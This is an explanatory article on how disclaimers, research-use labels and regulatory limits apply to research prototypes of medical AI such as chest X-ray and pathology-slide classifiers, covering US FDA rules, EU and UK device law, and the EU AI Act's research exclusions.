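# Safety Disclaimers and Deployment Limits for Research Prototypes of Medical AI

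## What a research prototype is and what its disclaimer is for

A research prototype of medical AI is a system built to study a medical task and not authorised for use in patient care. Its maker usually publishes it with a disclaimer, a statement that people should not use or rely on the system for certain purposes. The system may also have deployment limits, which restrict who may use it or for what. These limits can come from a law, a licence, an access control or a study protocol.

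Suppose a university laboratory trains a classifier on chest X-rays. The model takes an image and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The laboratory publishes a paper on the model's accuracy. On the same day, it posts the weights, which are the learned numbers the model needs to run, and a demo page where anyone can upload an X-ray and read the result. The page has the words "not for clinical use" beside the upload button.

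The University of Warwick's *X-Raydar* page provides weights, source code and an online platform for a classifier that screens X-rays for 37 findings. The team trained it on more than 2.5 million X-ray studies from six NHS hospitals and reported its validation in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They make it available to researchers for "non-clinical evaluation".

Such easy access is recent. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe wrote at Stanford in the early 1970s, applied about 600 rules to a patient's details to identify the bacteria behind a severe infection and recommend an antibiotic. In an evaluation at Stanford's medical school, eight infectious-disease specialists gave its prescriptions an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the faculty. Doctors never used it in practice. Some observers worried about who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, but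 the larger obstacle was the difficulty of using the program. MYCIN was not connected to other systems, a user had to type in every relevant fact, and it ran on a large time-shared computer.

*Chester* (2019) describes a free chest X-ray model, a prototype built by a group at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The code and weights download from a web address and run in the browser, even on a phone, while the patient's image stays on the device. Mila announced that the tool could reach millions of users free of charge, and added that it was "not for medical use yet". That warning was not widely repeated. Healthcare IT News relayed a magazine's pitch to patients, which promised diagnosis of 14 diseases about as well as a radiologist, with no co-pay and no prescription.

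### How the same code becomes a medical device

In law, a medical device is a product intended for a medical purpose, and software can be one. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", among other purposes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lists software by name and adds prediction and prognosis to the medical purposes. Neither definition depends on how accurate the product is. Congress has excluded some software from the US definition, including certain clinical decision support (software that gives information or recommendations to inform decisions about a patient's care). But the exemption for decision support does not cover software meant to analyse a medical image, as McNair and Price (2019) point out in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. An X-ray classifier offered for diagnosis is therefore a medical device in both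 the US and the EU.

The key words in that sentence are "offered for". The purpose for which someone offers a product is its intended use, or "intended purpose" in EU and UK law. Under the EU definition, this is based on the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. The position in Great Britain is similar. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a law firm's commentary, a maker's claims in instructions, labelling and promotion determine whether a product has a medical purpose. US regulation, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. The product's design or the circumstances of its distribution may also show that intent.

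Regulators want authorised products to have a clearly stated purpose. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats an inadequately defined purpose as a potential serious failure to meet device requirements. The laboratory's four-word disclaimer excludes a use but doesn't state what the classifier is for.

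A maker that wants to sell a device generally needs marketing authorisation, a term that covers clearance, approval and certification. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out the routes at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

- Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
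- The De Novo route takes novel devices of low or moderate risk.
- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk class and requires clinical evidence.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. In the EU, the manufacturer shows that its device complies with the regulation and puts the CE mark on it.

Giving a product away does not by itself exempt it from the EU rules, which cover any supply that is part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. A university's best argument would therefore be that its release is not commercial. *Open source software as a medical device*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute, warns that releasing software as open source changes none of the duties and that developers can place a device on the market unintentionally.

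A clinical investigation tests in people whether a device is safe and works as its maker hopes. The device being tested is called an investigational device, and the rules for these studies allow its use before marketing authorisation. Other research rules may also apply. McNair and Price note that most human-subjects research at federally funded institutions in the United States needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people taking part.

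The regulatory status of the laboratory's classifier can change with its use, even if the weights stay the same. While the researchers run it on archived X-rays to measure its accuracy, it is ordinarily only an object of research. A hospital that tries it on arriving patients to find out whether it is safe and effective is conducting a clinical investigation. A company that downloads the weights and sells them to emergency departments for sorting urgent cases has given them an intended use of its own, and it needs marketing authorisation regardless of what the laboratory wrote. Under US regulation, a distributor who intends an article for different uses from its supplier must provide labelling for the new uses.

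OsiriX sells a medical image viewer, OsiriX MD, that has FDA clearance. It also distributes OsiriX Lite, which it calls "the complete demo version" of the same program, with a notice in capitals that the software has no certification for primary diagnosis. *OsiriX founders look to take software to next level*, an earlier article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described a company that had obtained clearance for its own commercial version. The noncommercial versions had no clearance because the software was open-source and no single vendor controlled it. A missing authorisation may therefore mean only that nobody applied. It also means that no regulator has checked the evidence, and a user cannot tell from the notice whether the software would have passed.

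### Four statements that look alike

A sentence such as "not for clinical use" can appear in several places, and its force depends on which.

| Statement | Who writes it | Who reads it | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label prescribed by law | Lawmakers or regulators fix the words; the maker must attach them | Investigators, laboratories, inspectors | The regulator can act, and the maker may lose the exemption that let it supply the product |
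| Term in a licence | The owner of the rights in the code or weights | Anyone who downloads them, and companies that want to build on them | The owner can end the permission or sue; enforcement is a private matter |
| Caution in a paper or model card | The researchers | Other researchers, reviewers, developers choosing a model | Usually nothing directly, though a regulator may weigh the text as evidence of intended use |
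| Warning beside an answer | Whoever built the page or app | The clinician or patient about to act on the output | A patient may come to harm, and a court may examine who failed to take care |

The legal label is one condition of an exemption that lets a US sponsor (the person or company that initiates a study) ship an investigational device without marketing authorisation. Under the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the sponsor must put a prescribed caution on the device and may not promote it or represent it as safe or effective for the purpose under study. For devices that do not pose a significant risk, the exemption generally applies without an application to the FDA if the sponsor meets a list of conditions, including correct labelling, review-board approval and informed consent. The X-ray laboratory chose its own wording and did not write its disclaimer under these rules,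 so the disclaimer does not give it an exemption.

Licences are easy to misread because they can include statements that don't restrict use. For example, SPDX's *3D Slicer License v1.0*, which covers a free program for analysing medical images, includes a clause that the software "has been designed for research purposes only" and has no FDA review or approval. Yet according to the documentation for 3D Slicer, there is "no restriction on use", the program is not approved for clinical use, and users are responsible for compliance. When someone asked in a forum thread, *Clinical use of Slicer extensions?*, whether the licence forbids FDA-approved commercial products, the answer was that allowing them is one of its goals. The clause describes the software's status but doesn't forbid clinical use, so it isn't a deployment limit.

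Cautions in papers and model cards tend to be short. (A model card is a document published with a model that states its purpose, training data, performance and limits.) The Radiological Society of North America hosts a card, *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, with the phrase "not intended for clinical use in this study". The phrase covers only that study. NVIDIA ends the catalogue page for a downloadable chest X-ray classifier with one line saying that the model is an example and not for diagnosis. A developer who downloads the file through a script may never see that line.

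On-screen warnings have the opposite weakness, since they reach the person who needs them but don't carry over when someone reuses the model elsewhere. One individual's demo, *Chest X-ray Pathology Classifier*, has a notice above its example images stating that the tool is "NOT a medical device" and that users should always consult a professional. The demo runs on BiomedCLIP, a general-purpose model that other developers can build into their own pages with any notice they choose, or none. Similarly, the university laboratory has a caution in its paper and a warning on its demo page, but neither is included when someone copies the weights into a new app, and only a licence term would still bind that person.

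### Informing users, marking status, shifting responsibility

A disclaimer may inform users, mark the product's legal status, or move responsibility from the maker to the user. Makers often attempt all three in one paragraph. SimTK's help page *What does it mean that Slicer is for Research Use Only?*, written by Slicer's developers, informs users that the program "is not a fully tested and validated medical product". It marks the program's status by saying it is not intended for general clinical use, and it makes anyone who plans to use the program responsible for testing that it does what they need.

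For the X-ray laboratory, these purposes begin to conflict when it tries to say more than "not for clinical use". Suppose its classifier often misses a small collapsed lung on images from portable machines. A radiologist tempted to use the demo page would want to know that. But a notice such as "less reliable on portable images; have a radiologist confirm the result" reads like instructions for clinical use, and instructions are among the materials that define an intended purpose in EU law. Someone concerned only with legal status would delete the sentence. It is rather perverse that a prototype outside device law can carry only "not for clinical use", probably the least informative warning available, when the law requires more detail from the products it covers. The labelling of a US investigational device must describe relevant hazards and precautions, and the EU regulation prohibits makers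 from misleading users by failing to inform them of a likely risk.

Developers' ambitions for a prototype can also conflict with its legal status. The paper *CheXNet* (2017) reported an algorithm that detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists" and expressed the hope that the technology would widen access to imaging expertise where radiologists are scarce. Chester's makers designed it as a second opinion, to "confirm or aid" a user's diagnosis. The University of Warwick's page says X-Raydar can prioritise urgent cases or act as an automated second reader, one paragraph before offering it for non-clinical evaluation. Its developers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?*, wanted free release to "accelerate the adoption of automated systems in clinical settings". This need not be bad faith, because a team can hope for clinical use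 in five years and sincerely rule it out now, as Mila's "yet" does. But a visitor to the page still has to work out which sentences describe the present.

Making users responsible for clinical use is hard to reconcile with banning it, because it presupposes that some users will go ahead. Slicer's developers can accept that because they want companies to build on the code and take the result through FDA review. The same approach is harder to defend for a public demo page, because a patient who uploads an X-ray at home cannot validate a classifier or obtain a regulator's permission.

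A maker also cannot count on a disclaimer to transfer the risk to the user. The download page for OsiriX Lite says that users proceed at their own risk and excludes liability for any damages, even if the developers knew that damage was possible. The same page says that these exclusions "may not apply in all jurisdictions". McNair and Price explain that in the United States, state law determines when an injured person can recover damages from developers, clinicians or hospitals whose conduct fell below the standard of care. The patient whose X-ray is examined usually has no chance to read the terms, unlike the clinician who accepted them.

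## Labels for research use and for clinical investigation

US regulations fix the wording of four labels for medical products that have no marketing authorisation. Two of them, "research use only" (RUO) and "investigational use only" (IUO), are for in vitro diagnostics (IVDs), devices for examining specimens taken from the body, such as blood or tissue. Both appear in FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements*. The other two are cautions for investigational devices, set out in the eCFR's *Labeling of investigational devices*.

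| Label | Prescribed wording | Product it is for | Section of Title 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUO | "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." | An IVD in the laboratory research phase that nobody represents as an effective diagnostic | 809.10(c)(2)(i) |
| IUO | "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been established." | An IVD in testing before full commercial marketing | 809.10(c)(2)(ii) |
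| Investigational device caution | "CAUTION—Investigational device. Limited by Federal (or United States) law to investigational use." | Any device in a clinical investigation under Part 812, the investigational device rules | 812.5(a) |
| Animal research caution | "CAUTION—Device for investigational use in laboratory animals", followed by "or other tests that do not involve human subjects." | A device shipped solely for research on or with laboratory animals | 812.5(c) |

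Each label is one of the conditions for shipping the product without authorisation, and it does not protect a maker that sells the product for diagnosis.

### Research use only and investigational use only

The labels "research use only" (RUO) and "investigational use only" (IUO) mark different stages of development. FDA's guidance *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) describes an RUO product as one whose makers are still working out the design, such as software whose developers are trying to find the correct settings. The maker of an IUO product has moved on to testing how well it performs, often by comparing it with an established test on fresh or archived specimens.

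The RUO label also appears on laboratory tools that will never become diagnostics, such as an instrument researchers use to isolate a gene linked to a disease. The FDA accepts the label on these tools as long as the maker does not intend them to produce results for clinical use. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the label whether a product is an unfinished diagnostic or a finished laboratory tool.

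The FDA treats both labels as warnings against using the product in diagnosis or in managing patients. An older guide for FDA inspectors, *Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections in Vitro Diagnostics Devices*, is stricter about RUO products. Under the guide, an RUO product is mislabelled if a clinical study uses it on even one patient and the result goes to that patient's doctor or medical record, whether or not a second test confirms the result. The guide is undated and cites a draft policy from 1998, but it is still on the agency's website.

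The same guide bars any statement of performance characteristics from the labelling, because the study has yet to establish them. That would be a problem for a modern AI team, since a model card for a tissue-slide classifier would normally state its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). The 2013 guidance is easier to comply with, because it targets performance claims that suggest a clinical use. Under that test, a team that reports its figures as research findings on a named dataset is probably safe, but one that writes "detects 96% of cancers" at the top of the download page has a weaker case.

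### The four conditions for exempt diagnostic studies

Most IVD studies avoid the investigational device rules altogether. Section 812.2(c)(3) in the eCFR exempts the investigation of a diagnostic device if the sponsor meets the applicable labelling requirements of section 809.10(c) and the testing meets four conditions:

- It is noninvasive.
- It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
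- It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a subject.
- Nobody uses it as a diagnostic procedure without confirming the diagnosis by another, medically established product or procedure.

"Noninvasive" is defined broadly here and includes drawing blood from a vein and using tissue left over from samples that doctors took for other reasons. A team can therefore run its slide classifier on leftover tissue from earlier biopsies. It loses the exemption if it takes new biopsies purely for the study, because the FDA guide lists tissue biopsy as a sampling procedure that presents significant risk.

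The diagnosis must be confirmed by the established method even when the sponsor believes the new test is better. The FDA guide acknowledges that sponsors often believe this, since a better test is usually the reason for making a new product.

An exempt study still needs ethics review because, according to the FDA guide, the regulations on institutional review boards and informed consent contain no exception for IVDs. The board must approve the protocol and consent materials before the study begins, but it can use a faster procedure for most IVD research because the risk is minimal.

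### Promotion, price and claims of safety

A study that does not qualify for an exemption comes under Part 812, and the device must have the investigational caution on it. Four bans come with it. Under section 812.7 in the eCFR, sponsors, investigators and anyone acting for them may not:

- promote or test market the device before the FDA has approved it for commercial distribution;
- charge subjects or investigators more than is needed to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling;
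- unduly prolong the investigation;
- represent the device as safe or effective for the purposes under investigation.

Section 812.5(b) repeats the ban on safety and effectiveness claims for the labelling itself, and also prohibits any statement that is false or misleading.

The price limit is looser than it sounds, at least for software, because the sponsor may recover research and development costs as well as the cost of making copies. Research and development make up nearly all the cost of an AI system, since copying a model costs almost nothing. The section has no formula for dividing these costs among the hospitals in a study. A sponsor that needs FDA approval for its study must state in its application how much it will charge and explain why the sale is not commercialisation.

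The ban on claims is harder for researchers to apply, because publishing results is part of their job. The equivalent FDA rule for investigational drugs includes a sentence protecting the exchange of scientific information, but section 812.7 does not. Reporting a classifier's accuracy on a test set is very different from claiming that the device is safe and effective. But CheXNet's claim of outperforming practising radiologists, though acceptable in a research paper, would be risky in a brochure for hospitals taking part in an investigation.

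These bans are in Part 812, so they do not apply directly to an IVD study that is exempt from it. Other FDA restrictions have much the same effect. An RUO product must not be represented as an effective diagnostic, and in its guide the FDA expects a sponsor to control distribution so that it does not appear to be commercialising an unauthorised device. A company can still sell an ordinary RUO laboratory instrument at a profit, because the instrument is a research tool and not the device under study.

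### Why a slide classifier is an IVD and an X-ray classifier is not

US law puts tissue-slide classifiers and chest X-ray classifiers in different categories, even though the two can be almost the same program. Each takes an image file and returns probabilities, and a team could train both with the same code.

The definition of an in vitro diagnostic (IVD) covers products for collecting, preparing and examining specimens. A pathology slide holds a specimen, a thin slice of tissue from a patient. In its classification rules, the FDA describes software that evaluates scanned pathology slides as an IVD device, even though the software examines only the scan. An X-ray is a picture of the body itself, with no specimen involved, and the FDA regulates software that analyses it as a radiology device.

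The developer of the slide classifier can therefore use the RUO and IUO labels. In the 2013 guidance, the FDA confirms that stand-alone IVD software with either label may go to "entities conducting research or investigations with the software". A public download link does not fit that description well, because the developer does not know whether the people who download the software are conducting research.

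The X-ray developer cannot use RUO or IUO as legal categories. These rules do not stop the laboratory from writing "for research use only" as an ordinary description if it is true, but the phrase carries no exemption.

It would be a mistake for the X-ray laboratory to borrow one of the official cautions. The investigational caution describes the device as limited by federal law to investigational use, which is misleading if there is no investigation. The regulation prescribes the animal research caution only for devices shipped solely for animal research, although the caution's wording extends to "other tests that do not involve human subjects", which may include a test on archived images. The matching exemption in section 812.2(c)(6) has the same limit. The laboratory would do better to state in its own words that the software is a research prototype, that no regulator has authorised it,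 and that the laboratory does not offer it for diagnosing or treating patients.

It is less clear whether an X-ray study can use the exemption in section 812.2(c)(3). The exemption is for "a diagnostic device", and an X-ray classifier is a diagnostic device in the ordinary sense. A developer could argue that none of the IVD labelling requirements is "applicable" to X-ray software, so only the four conditions matter. But the labelling section that the exemption refers to covers only IVDs, and the FDA guide describes the exemption as one for IVD investigations. The developer's argument is reasonable but risky, because if it is wrong, the investigation breaks the rules. The alternative is to follow Part 812's abbreviated requirements, which are not especially burdensome. They apply to devices that do not pose a significant risk, and they do not require an application to the FDA.

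### The chest X-ray classifier at four stages

The table shows which US label and approvals apply as the X-ray classifier moves from the laboratory to routine use. The last column gives the label for a slide classifier at the same stage.

| Stage | Label for the X-ray classifier | Approvals for the X-ray classifier | Label for a slide classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived images | None prescribed | Ethics review if the images are identifiable; no FDA application | RUO in early development, IUO in a performance study |
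| Hidden output on live patients | Investigational device caution, on a cautious reading | Ethics approval, including a finding that the risk is not significant; informed consent or a waiver | IUO, if the four conditions are met |
| Output shown to doctors in a study | Investigational device caution | Ethics approval and informed consent; FDA approval as well if the risk is significant | IUO if an established method confirms each diagnosis, otherwise the investigational device caution |
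| Routine use | Ordinary device labelling | Marketing authorisation | "For In Vitro Diagnostic Use", with marketing authorisation where the product needs it |

Research on archived images is a clinical investigation only if it has human subjects. The eCFR defines a subject as a person "on whom or on whose specimen" someone uses the device, or who serves as a control. Running a classifier on an X-ray file from five years ago does not obviously involve using it on anyone, but running a slide classifier on tissue from five years ago does involve a specimen, so that patient can be a subject even if nobody contacts them. This is odd, since the two patients are in the same position.

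The federal rules on human-subjects research, which are separate from device law, cover research on identifiable private information. A university will therefore usually want its ethics office to look at the project, and the office may find that no review is necessary if the images no longer contain identifying details. Privacy law determines whether the hospital may share the images at all.

The second stage is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data while its output is hidden from those giving care. Developers run silent trials because good results on archived images may not hold up on new patients. The safer course is to treat the trial as an investigation under the abbreviated requirements, even though a sponsor could argue that the classifier is still not used "on" anyone because it reads a copy of the image and changes nothing. The patients are now identifiable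 people in the middle of their care, and the purpose is to learn whether the device works. Under the abbreviated requirements, the sponsor labels the device, monitors the study, keeps records, makes reports, obeys the ban on promotion, and briefly explains to the review board why the device does not pose a significant risk.

That explanation should be easy to write. Under section 812.3(m) in the eCFR, a device poses a significant risk if it falls into one of four groups:

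- an implant with the potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare;
- a device for supporting or sustaining life, with the same potential;
- a device of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease or otherwise preventing impairment of health, with the same potential;
- any other device that presents a potential for serious risk to a subject.

The third test requires both substantial importance in diagnosis and a potential for serious risk. The X-ray classifier meets the first requirement, but an output that no doctor sees seems unlikely to seriously harm a patient. Asking every patient for consent may be impractical in a trial where the classifier processes each X-ray as it arrives. Since January 2024, FDA rules have allowed a review board to waive consent for minimal-risk investigations that meet certain conditions.

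A silent trial is no longer silent once the classifier's output affects care. This happens if, for example, the classifier flags a collapsed lung that the doctors appear to have missed and a researcher phones the ward. The call may well be the right thing to do, but the protocol should settle in advance who sees the results, how soon, and what they do about an urgent finding. If the protocol provides for calls to the ward, the review board ought to assess the trial as one in which doctors receive the output.

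When doctors see the classifier's output, the risk depends on the study's design. If the radiologist writes a report before looking at the classifier's answer, the patient gets at least the usual reading, although the radiologist could still change a correct report because of a confident wrong answer. If the classifier instead sorts the queue and moves apparently normal X-rays to the back, a patient with a collapsed lung that it missed might wait for hours. Even though both studies use the same software with the same accuracy, there is a much stronger case for classifying the second as a significant-risk study.

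The sponsor makes this judgement first and the review board can disagree. The FDA can overrule them both by notifying the sponsor that it must apply for approval. If the risk is significant, the sponsor may not begin until the FDA has approved the application. According to the eCFR, the application must include:

- the investigational plan and a report of earlier investigations;
- a description of how the sponsor makes and controls the device;
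- the agreements that investigators sign;
- the labelling and the consent materials.

For an academic group, the report of earlier investigations is a good reason to do the silent trial properly.

A slide classifier may keep its IUO label at this stage only if an established method, in practice a pathologist's own reading, confirms each diagnosis. The reading is doubtful confirmation if the pathologist has already seen the classifier's answer, so a careful protocol has the pathologist commit to a diagnosis before seeing it.

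The research labels no longer apply once the X-ray classifier is in routine use. It then needs marketing authorisation and the accompanying labelling, although tools that a hospital builds for its own patients raise separate questions. The move from study to routine use can happen without anyone deciding on it, as when a trial ends, the doctors have come to like the tool, and the hospital leaves it switched on. The investigational caution is then inaccurate, because the classifier is no longer under investigation. The sponsor cannot solve this by keeping the study open, because unduly prolonging an investigation is banned.

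### Showing an unauthorised device at a trade fair

FDA's *CPG Sec. 300.600 Commercial Distribution with Regard to Premarket Notification (Section 510(k))* (1987), which dates back to a 1978 advisory opinion, lets a firm display or advertise a device while a 510(k) submission is pending. Until the FDA decides, the firm may not accept orders that could lead to a sale, or be prepared to accept them, except for research or investigational use.

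A company with a pending 510(k) for its X-ray classifier can therefore demonstrate it at a radiology congress and hand out leaflets, but it cannot take a hospital's order for delivery after clearance. The policy mentions only 510(k) submissions, so it does not cover a university group that has submitted nothing or a company seeking De Novo classification or premarket approval.

The policy is in tension with section 812.7, which prohibits promoting an investigational device until the FDA has approved it for commercial distribution. A company may have a 510(k) pending while a clinical study of the same device is still running, a situation the display policy does not mention. A cautious company would keep the device out of its advertising during the study, or ask the FDA first. Endovascular Today, a trade magazine that pointed exhibitors to the policy in 2005, listed seizure, injunctions, prosecution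 and civil penalties among the possible consequences of breaking the law.

### Research and investigation labels in the EU and Great Britain

The EU's IVD Regulation does not apply to research-use-only products unless the manufacturer specifically intends them for diagnostic examination. Unlike the US rules, it does not prescribe a sentence for their labels, but the label serves a similar purpose. According to Johner Institute's *For Research Use Only (RUO)*, manufacturers use the label to declare that a product is not for diagnostic procedures, which spares them the documentation that a CE-marked IVD needs. Some medical laboratories use the products for diagnosis anyway, sometimes with the manufacturer's knowledge.

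The EU exclusion is narrower than the American label in one respect. A US developer can put RUO on a slide classifier that it hopes to turn into a cancer test, while the work is still in the laboratory phase. In the EU, a developer with that plan already has a diagnostic purpose, so the research exclusion fits poorly. The developer can better argue that it has not yet placed the classifier on the market or put it into service. Once it supplies the classifier for a study of how well it performs, the classifier becomes a "device for performance study" and must be labelled as one. The IVD Regulation also has its own version of the line between hidden and visible output. If the results may influence decisions about a patient's care, the study is "interventional" and needs an application to the national authority.

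The X-ray classifier comes under the Medical Device Regulation instead. A device intended only for clinical investigation must have the words "exclusively for clinical investigation" on its label. Like the similar US caution, this label does not state how accurate or safe the device is. An investigation meant to support a CE mark needs an ethics review and an application to the national authority. For non-invasive devices outside the highest risk class, the sponsor can generally start once the authority has validated the application, unless the ethics committee has refused or national law requires more. A university study with no such commercial aim falls largely under national rules, so the same protocol may need different approvals in Germany and Spain.

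Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives, and the MHRA has been revising them. The regulations have kept the "exclusively for clinical investigations" label. A manufacturer planning an investigation of an unauthorised device must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before it starts and also needs a favourable ethics opinion. IVDs have a separate category, the device for performance evaluation, which excludes products for research with no medical objective. Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations.

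### The AI Act's exclusions for research

The EU's AI Act has its own research exclusions, in two paragraphs of *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They remove duties under the AI Act only, so a classifier can be outside the Act and still be a medical device.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model built to study how neural networks read X-rays would qualify, but the word "sole" makes it harder to exclude a model like X-Raydar, whose developers hope that hospitals will one day use it.

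Article 2(8) is more useful to most medical teams because it does not require a purely scientific purpose. It excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act before a system is placed on the market or put into service. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* confirms that this includes product-oriented research. The exclusion ends if a system within the Act's scope is then placed on the market or put into service.

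Neither paragraph exempts everything a research group does with AI. Under the same recital (artificialintelligenceact.eu), any other AI system that researchers use in their work remains subject to the Act. A hospital that buys a commercial triage tool and uses it in a study therefore cannot claim a research exemption for the tool.

A public demo page may also bring a research prototype under the AI Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that a model combined with a user interface counts as an AI system, and that a research demo on a website can too. The Act's duties depend on what the system is for and on whether someone has placed it on the market or put it into service. The X-ray laboratory's upload button is more likely to trigger these duties than its paper is. Offering the demo for free does not exempt the laboratory, because the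 Act's definition of a provider includes those who supply a system free of charge. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems, but not if someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) sets the main limit on its exclusion, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A study in which doctors see the classifier's output is real-world testing, but the status of a silent trial is less certain. In a blog summary of a research paper, the vendor OwnYourAI describes a hospital system that sends live data back to the laboratory and shows no output on site, and notes that the system still operates outside the laboratory even though its outputs stay inside. A vendor's blog is weak authority,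 but the reasoning fits the Act's definition, which depends on where the testing takes place and does not mention who sees the result.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), writing in *BioLaw Journal*, argue that the research privilege no longer covers a system once someone uses it in a real environment with real data. This seems too broad for Article 2(6), which covers systems already "put into service" for science, implying some actual use, and has no exception for real-world testing. A university that runs a silent trial purely to study how models behave on live data therefore has a reasonable claim to the scientific exclusion, but a company that runs the same trial to support a CE mark does not. Many hospital projects serve both purposes, with a university team and a company sharing the data. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes the boundaries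 between laboratory and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, as often blurred.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It amended the Act without changing Article 2(6) or 2(8), but it did change two things that affect medical prototypes.

The X-ray classifier would normally be a high-risk system under the AI Act, which gives that status to AI products that need a third-party assessment under device law. The high-risk requirements will now apply to such products from 2 August 2028, and to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

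The other change concerns Article 60 of the Act, which sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before they reach the market. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real world testing provision*, the article has been in force since 2 August 2026. It originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but the recitals to the European Union amendment extend it to products such as medical devices, without affecting other EU or national law on testing them. A hospital testing the X-ray classifier therefore cannot treat the AI Act as a substitute for the clinical investigation rules.

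Losing the research exclusion would have limited consequences under the AI Act for a hospital study starting in December 2026, because most of the high-risk duties will not apply until more than a year and a half later, but the device rules already apply in full. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where AI Act duties may be limited because device law provides equal protection. A team designing a study for 2028 cannot yet know exactly which duties it will face.

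British developers may also have to follow these dates, because the Act applies to providers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. For example, it would cover a British company that runs its classifier on servers in Coventry and sends the results to a clinic in Dublin.

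## When regulators disregard a disclaimer

A developer who relies on a disclaimer to stay outside device law is making an argument in three steps:

1. The developer states that the system is not for clinical use.
2. It follows that the developer does not intend the system for clinical use.
3. It follows that device law does not apply.

The US rule on intended use, section 801.4 of Title 21, causes trouble at every step.

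### The developer's argument under the US rule

The first step is true but incomplete. The disclaimer is in writing, but under section 801.4 in the eCFR, any of a maker's expressions can show its intent, including advertising, oral statements and what its representatives say. The X-ray laboratory may also have issued a press release, given a conference talk, or sent an email in which a postdoc assures a radiologist that the model should work with her portable machine. If these present the classifier as an aid to diagnosis, the laboratory has made conflicting statements, and the rule does not give the disclaimer priority.

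US law judges a product's intended use by "objective intent", which means the intent that outward facts show, whatever the maker declares. *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021), which the FDA published when it last revised the rule, collects the case law. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, a federal court in Puerto Rico considered who the customers were, how they used the gloves, and what the labels claimed. It held that a maker cannot settle the matter by saying it never meant to sell a device. In 1985, an appeals court treated "incense" marked "not for drug use" as a drug because the seller meant it as a substitute for cocaine. The FDA's examples also include sellers who offered cheap alternatives to Viagra or Botox under labels such as "herbal" or "for research only".

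None of these sellers resembles a university laboratory. Most of them knew what their customers wanted, and their labels were a pretence. A laboratory that only wants other researchers to study its classifier means what its label says. The cases establish that other evidence can outweigh a label, but they give less guidance on how much evidence is needed when the maker is sincere.

Lawyers also dispute how far the FDA can look beyond a manufacturer's claims to determine a product's intended use. An article in The National Law Review argues that courts, with very limited exceptions, have judged intended use by the manufacturer's promotional claims. The FDA replies in the Federal Register that very few courts, if any, have refused to consider other evidence because it was not promotional. Both can be right, since a court that has an incriminating advertisement rarely needs other evidence. The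 Supreme Court left the question open in a 2000 tobacco case, although four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed".

The FDA concedes that claims matter more when a product has no effect of its own. Honey, for example, becomes a drug only when someone sells it as a cure. A classifier that prints "pneumonia, 87%" over a patient's X-ray is quite different, because anyone can see what the output is for without reading marketing claims.

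A maker's knowledge of how people use its product can also show intent. Under Section 801.4, a firm is not treated as intending a new use merely because it knows that health care providers are using its device that way. But this protection covers only devices that already have marketing authorisation or are exempt from it, not research prototypes. If a clinic writes to the X-ray laboratory to say how well the demo page is working on its patients, that email is potential evidence against the laboratory. The sensible response is to write back telling the clinic to stop, and to keep a copy of the reply.

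The third step fails for two reasons. First, the legal test is whether the maker intends the product for diagnosis or another medical purpose, not whether it is for "clinical use." Someone who uploads an X-ray at home is plainly looking for a diagnosis, even outside a clinic. Second, a genuine research product can still be a device, as with diagnostics labeled "research use only" (RUO) or "investigational use only" (IUO).

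If a company puts an RUO label on a test that it intends for patients, the FDA considers the product misbranded because the label is false or misleading. This charge is in addition to the charge of selling an unauthorised device.

### Conduct that contradicts a research label

The FDA's 2013 guidance on RUO and IUO products, which the agency still lists as final, gives the most detailed account of what undermines a research label. It is not binding and covers only in vitro diagnostics, but it applies the general rule in section 801.4, so the makers of an X-ray classifier can also learn from it.

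| Activity | Conduct that conflicts with the label | Conduct that is usually compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Performance claims, product names or descriptions that suggest diagnostic use | Talks that carry appropriate warnings about the product's research status |
| Instructions | Explaining what a result means for a patient | Basic directions for setting up the product and using it in research |
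| Sales | Routine calls to clinical laboratories that do no research | Supplying people who are doing research with the product |
| Support | Helping a clinical laboratory validate a test for use on patients | Repairs, maintenance and software updates |

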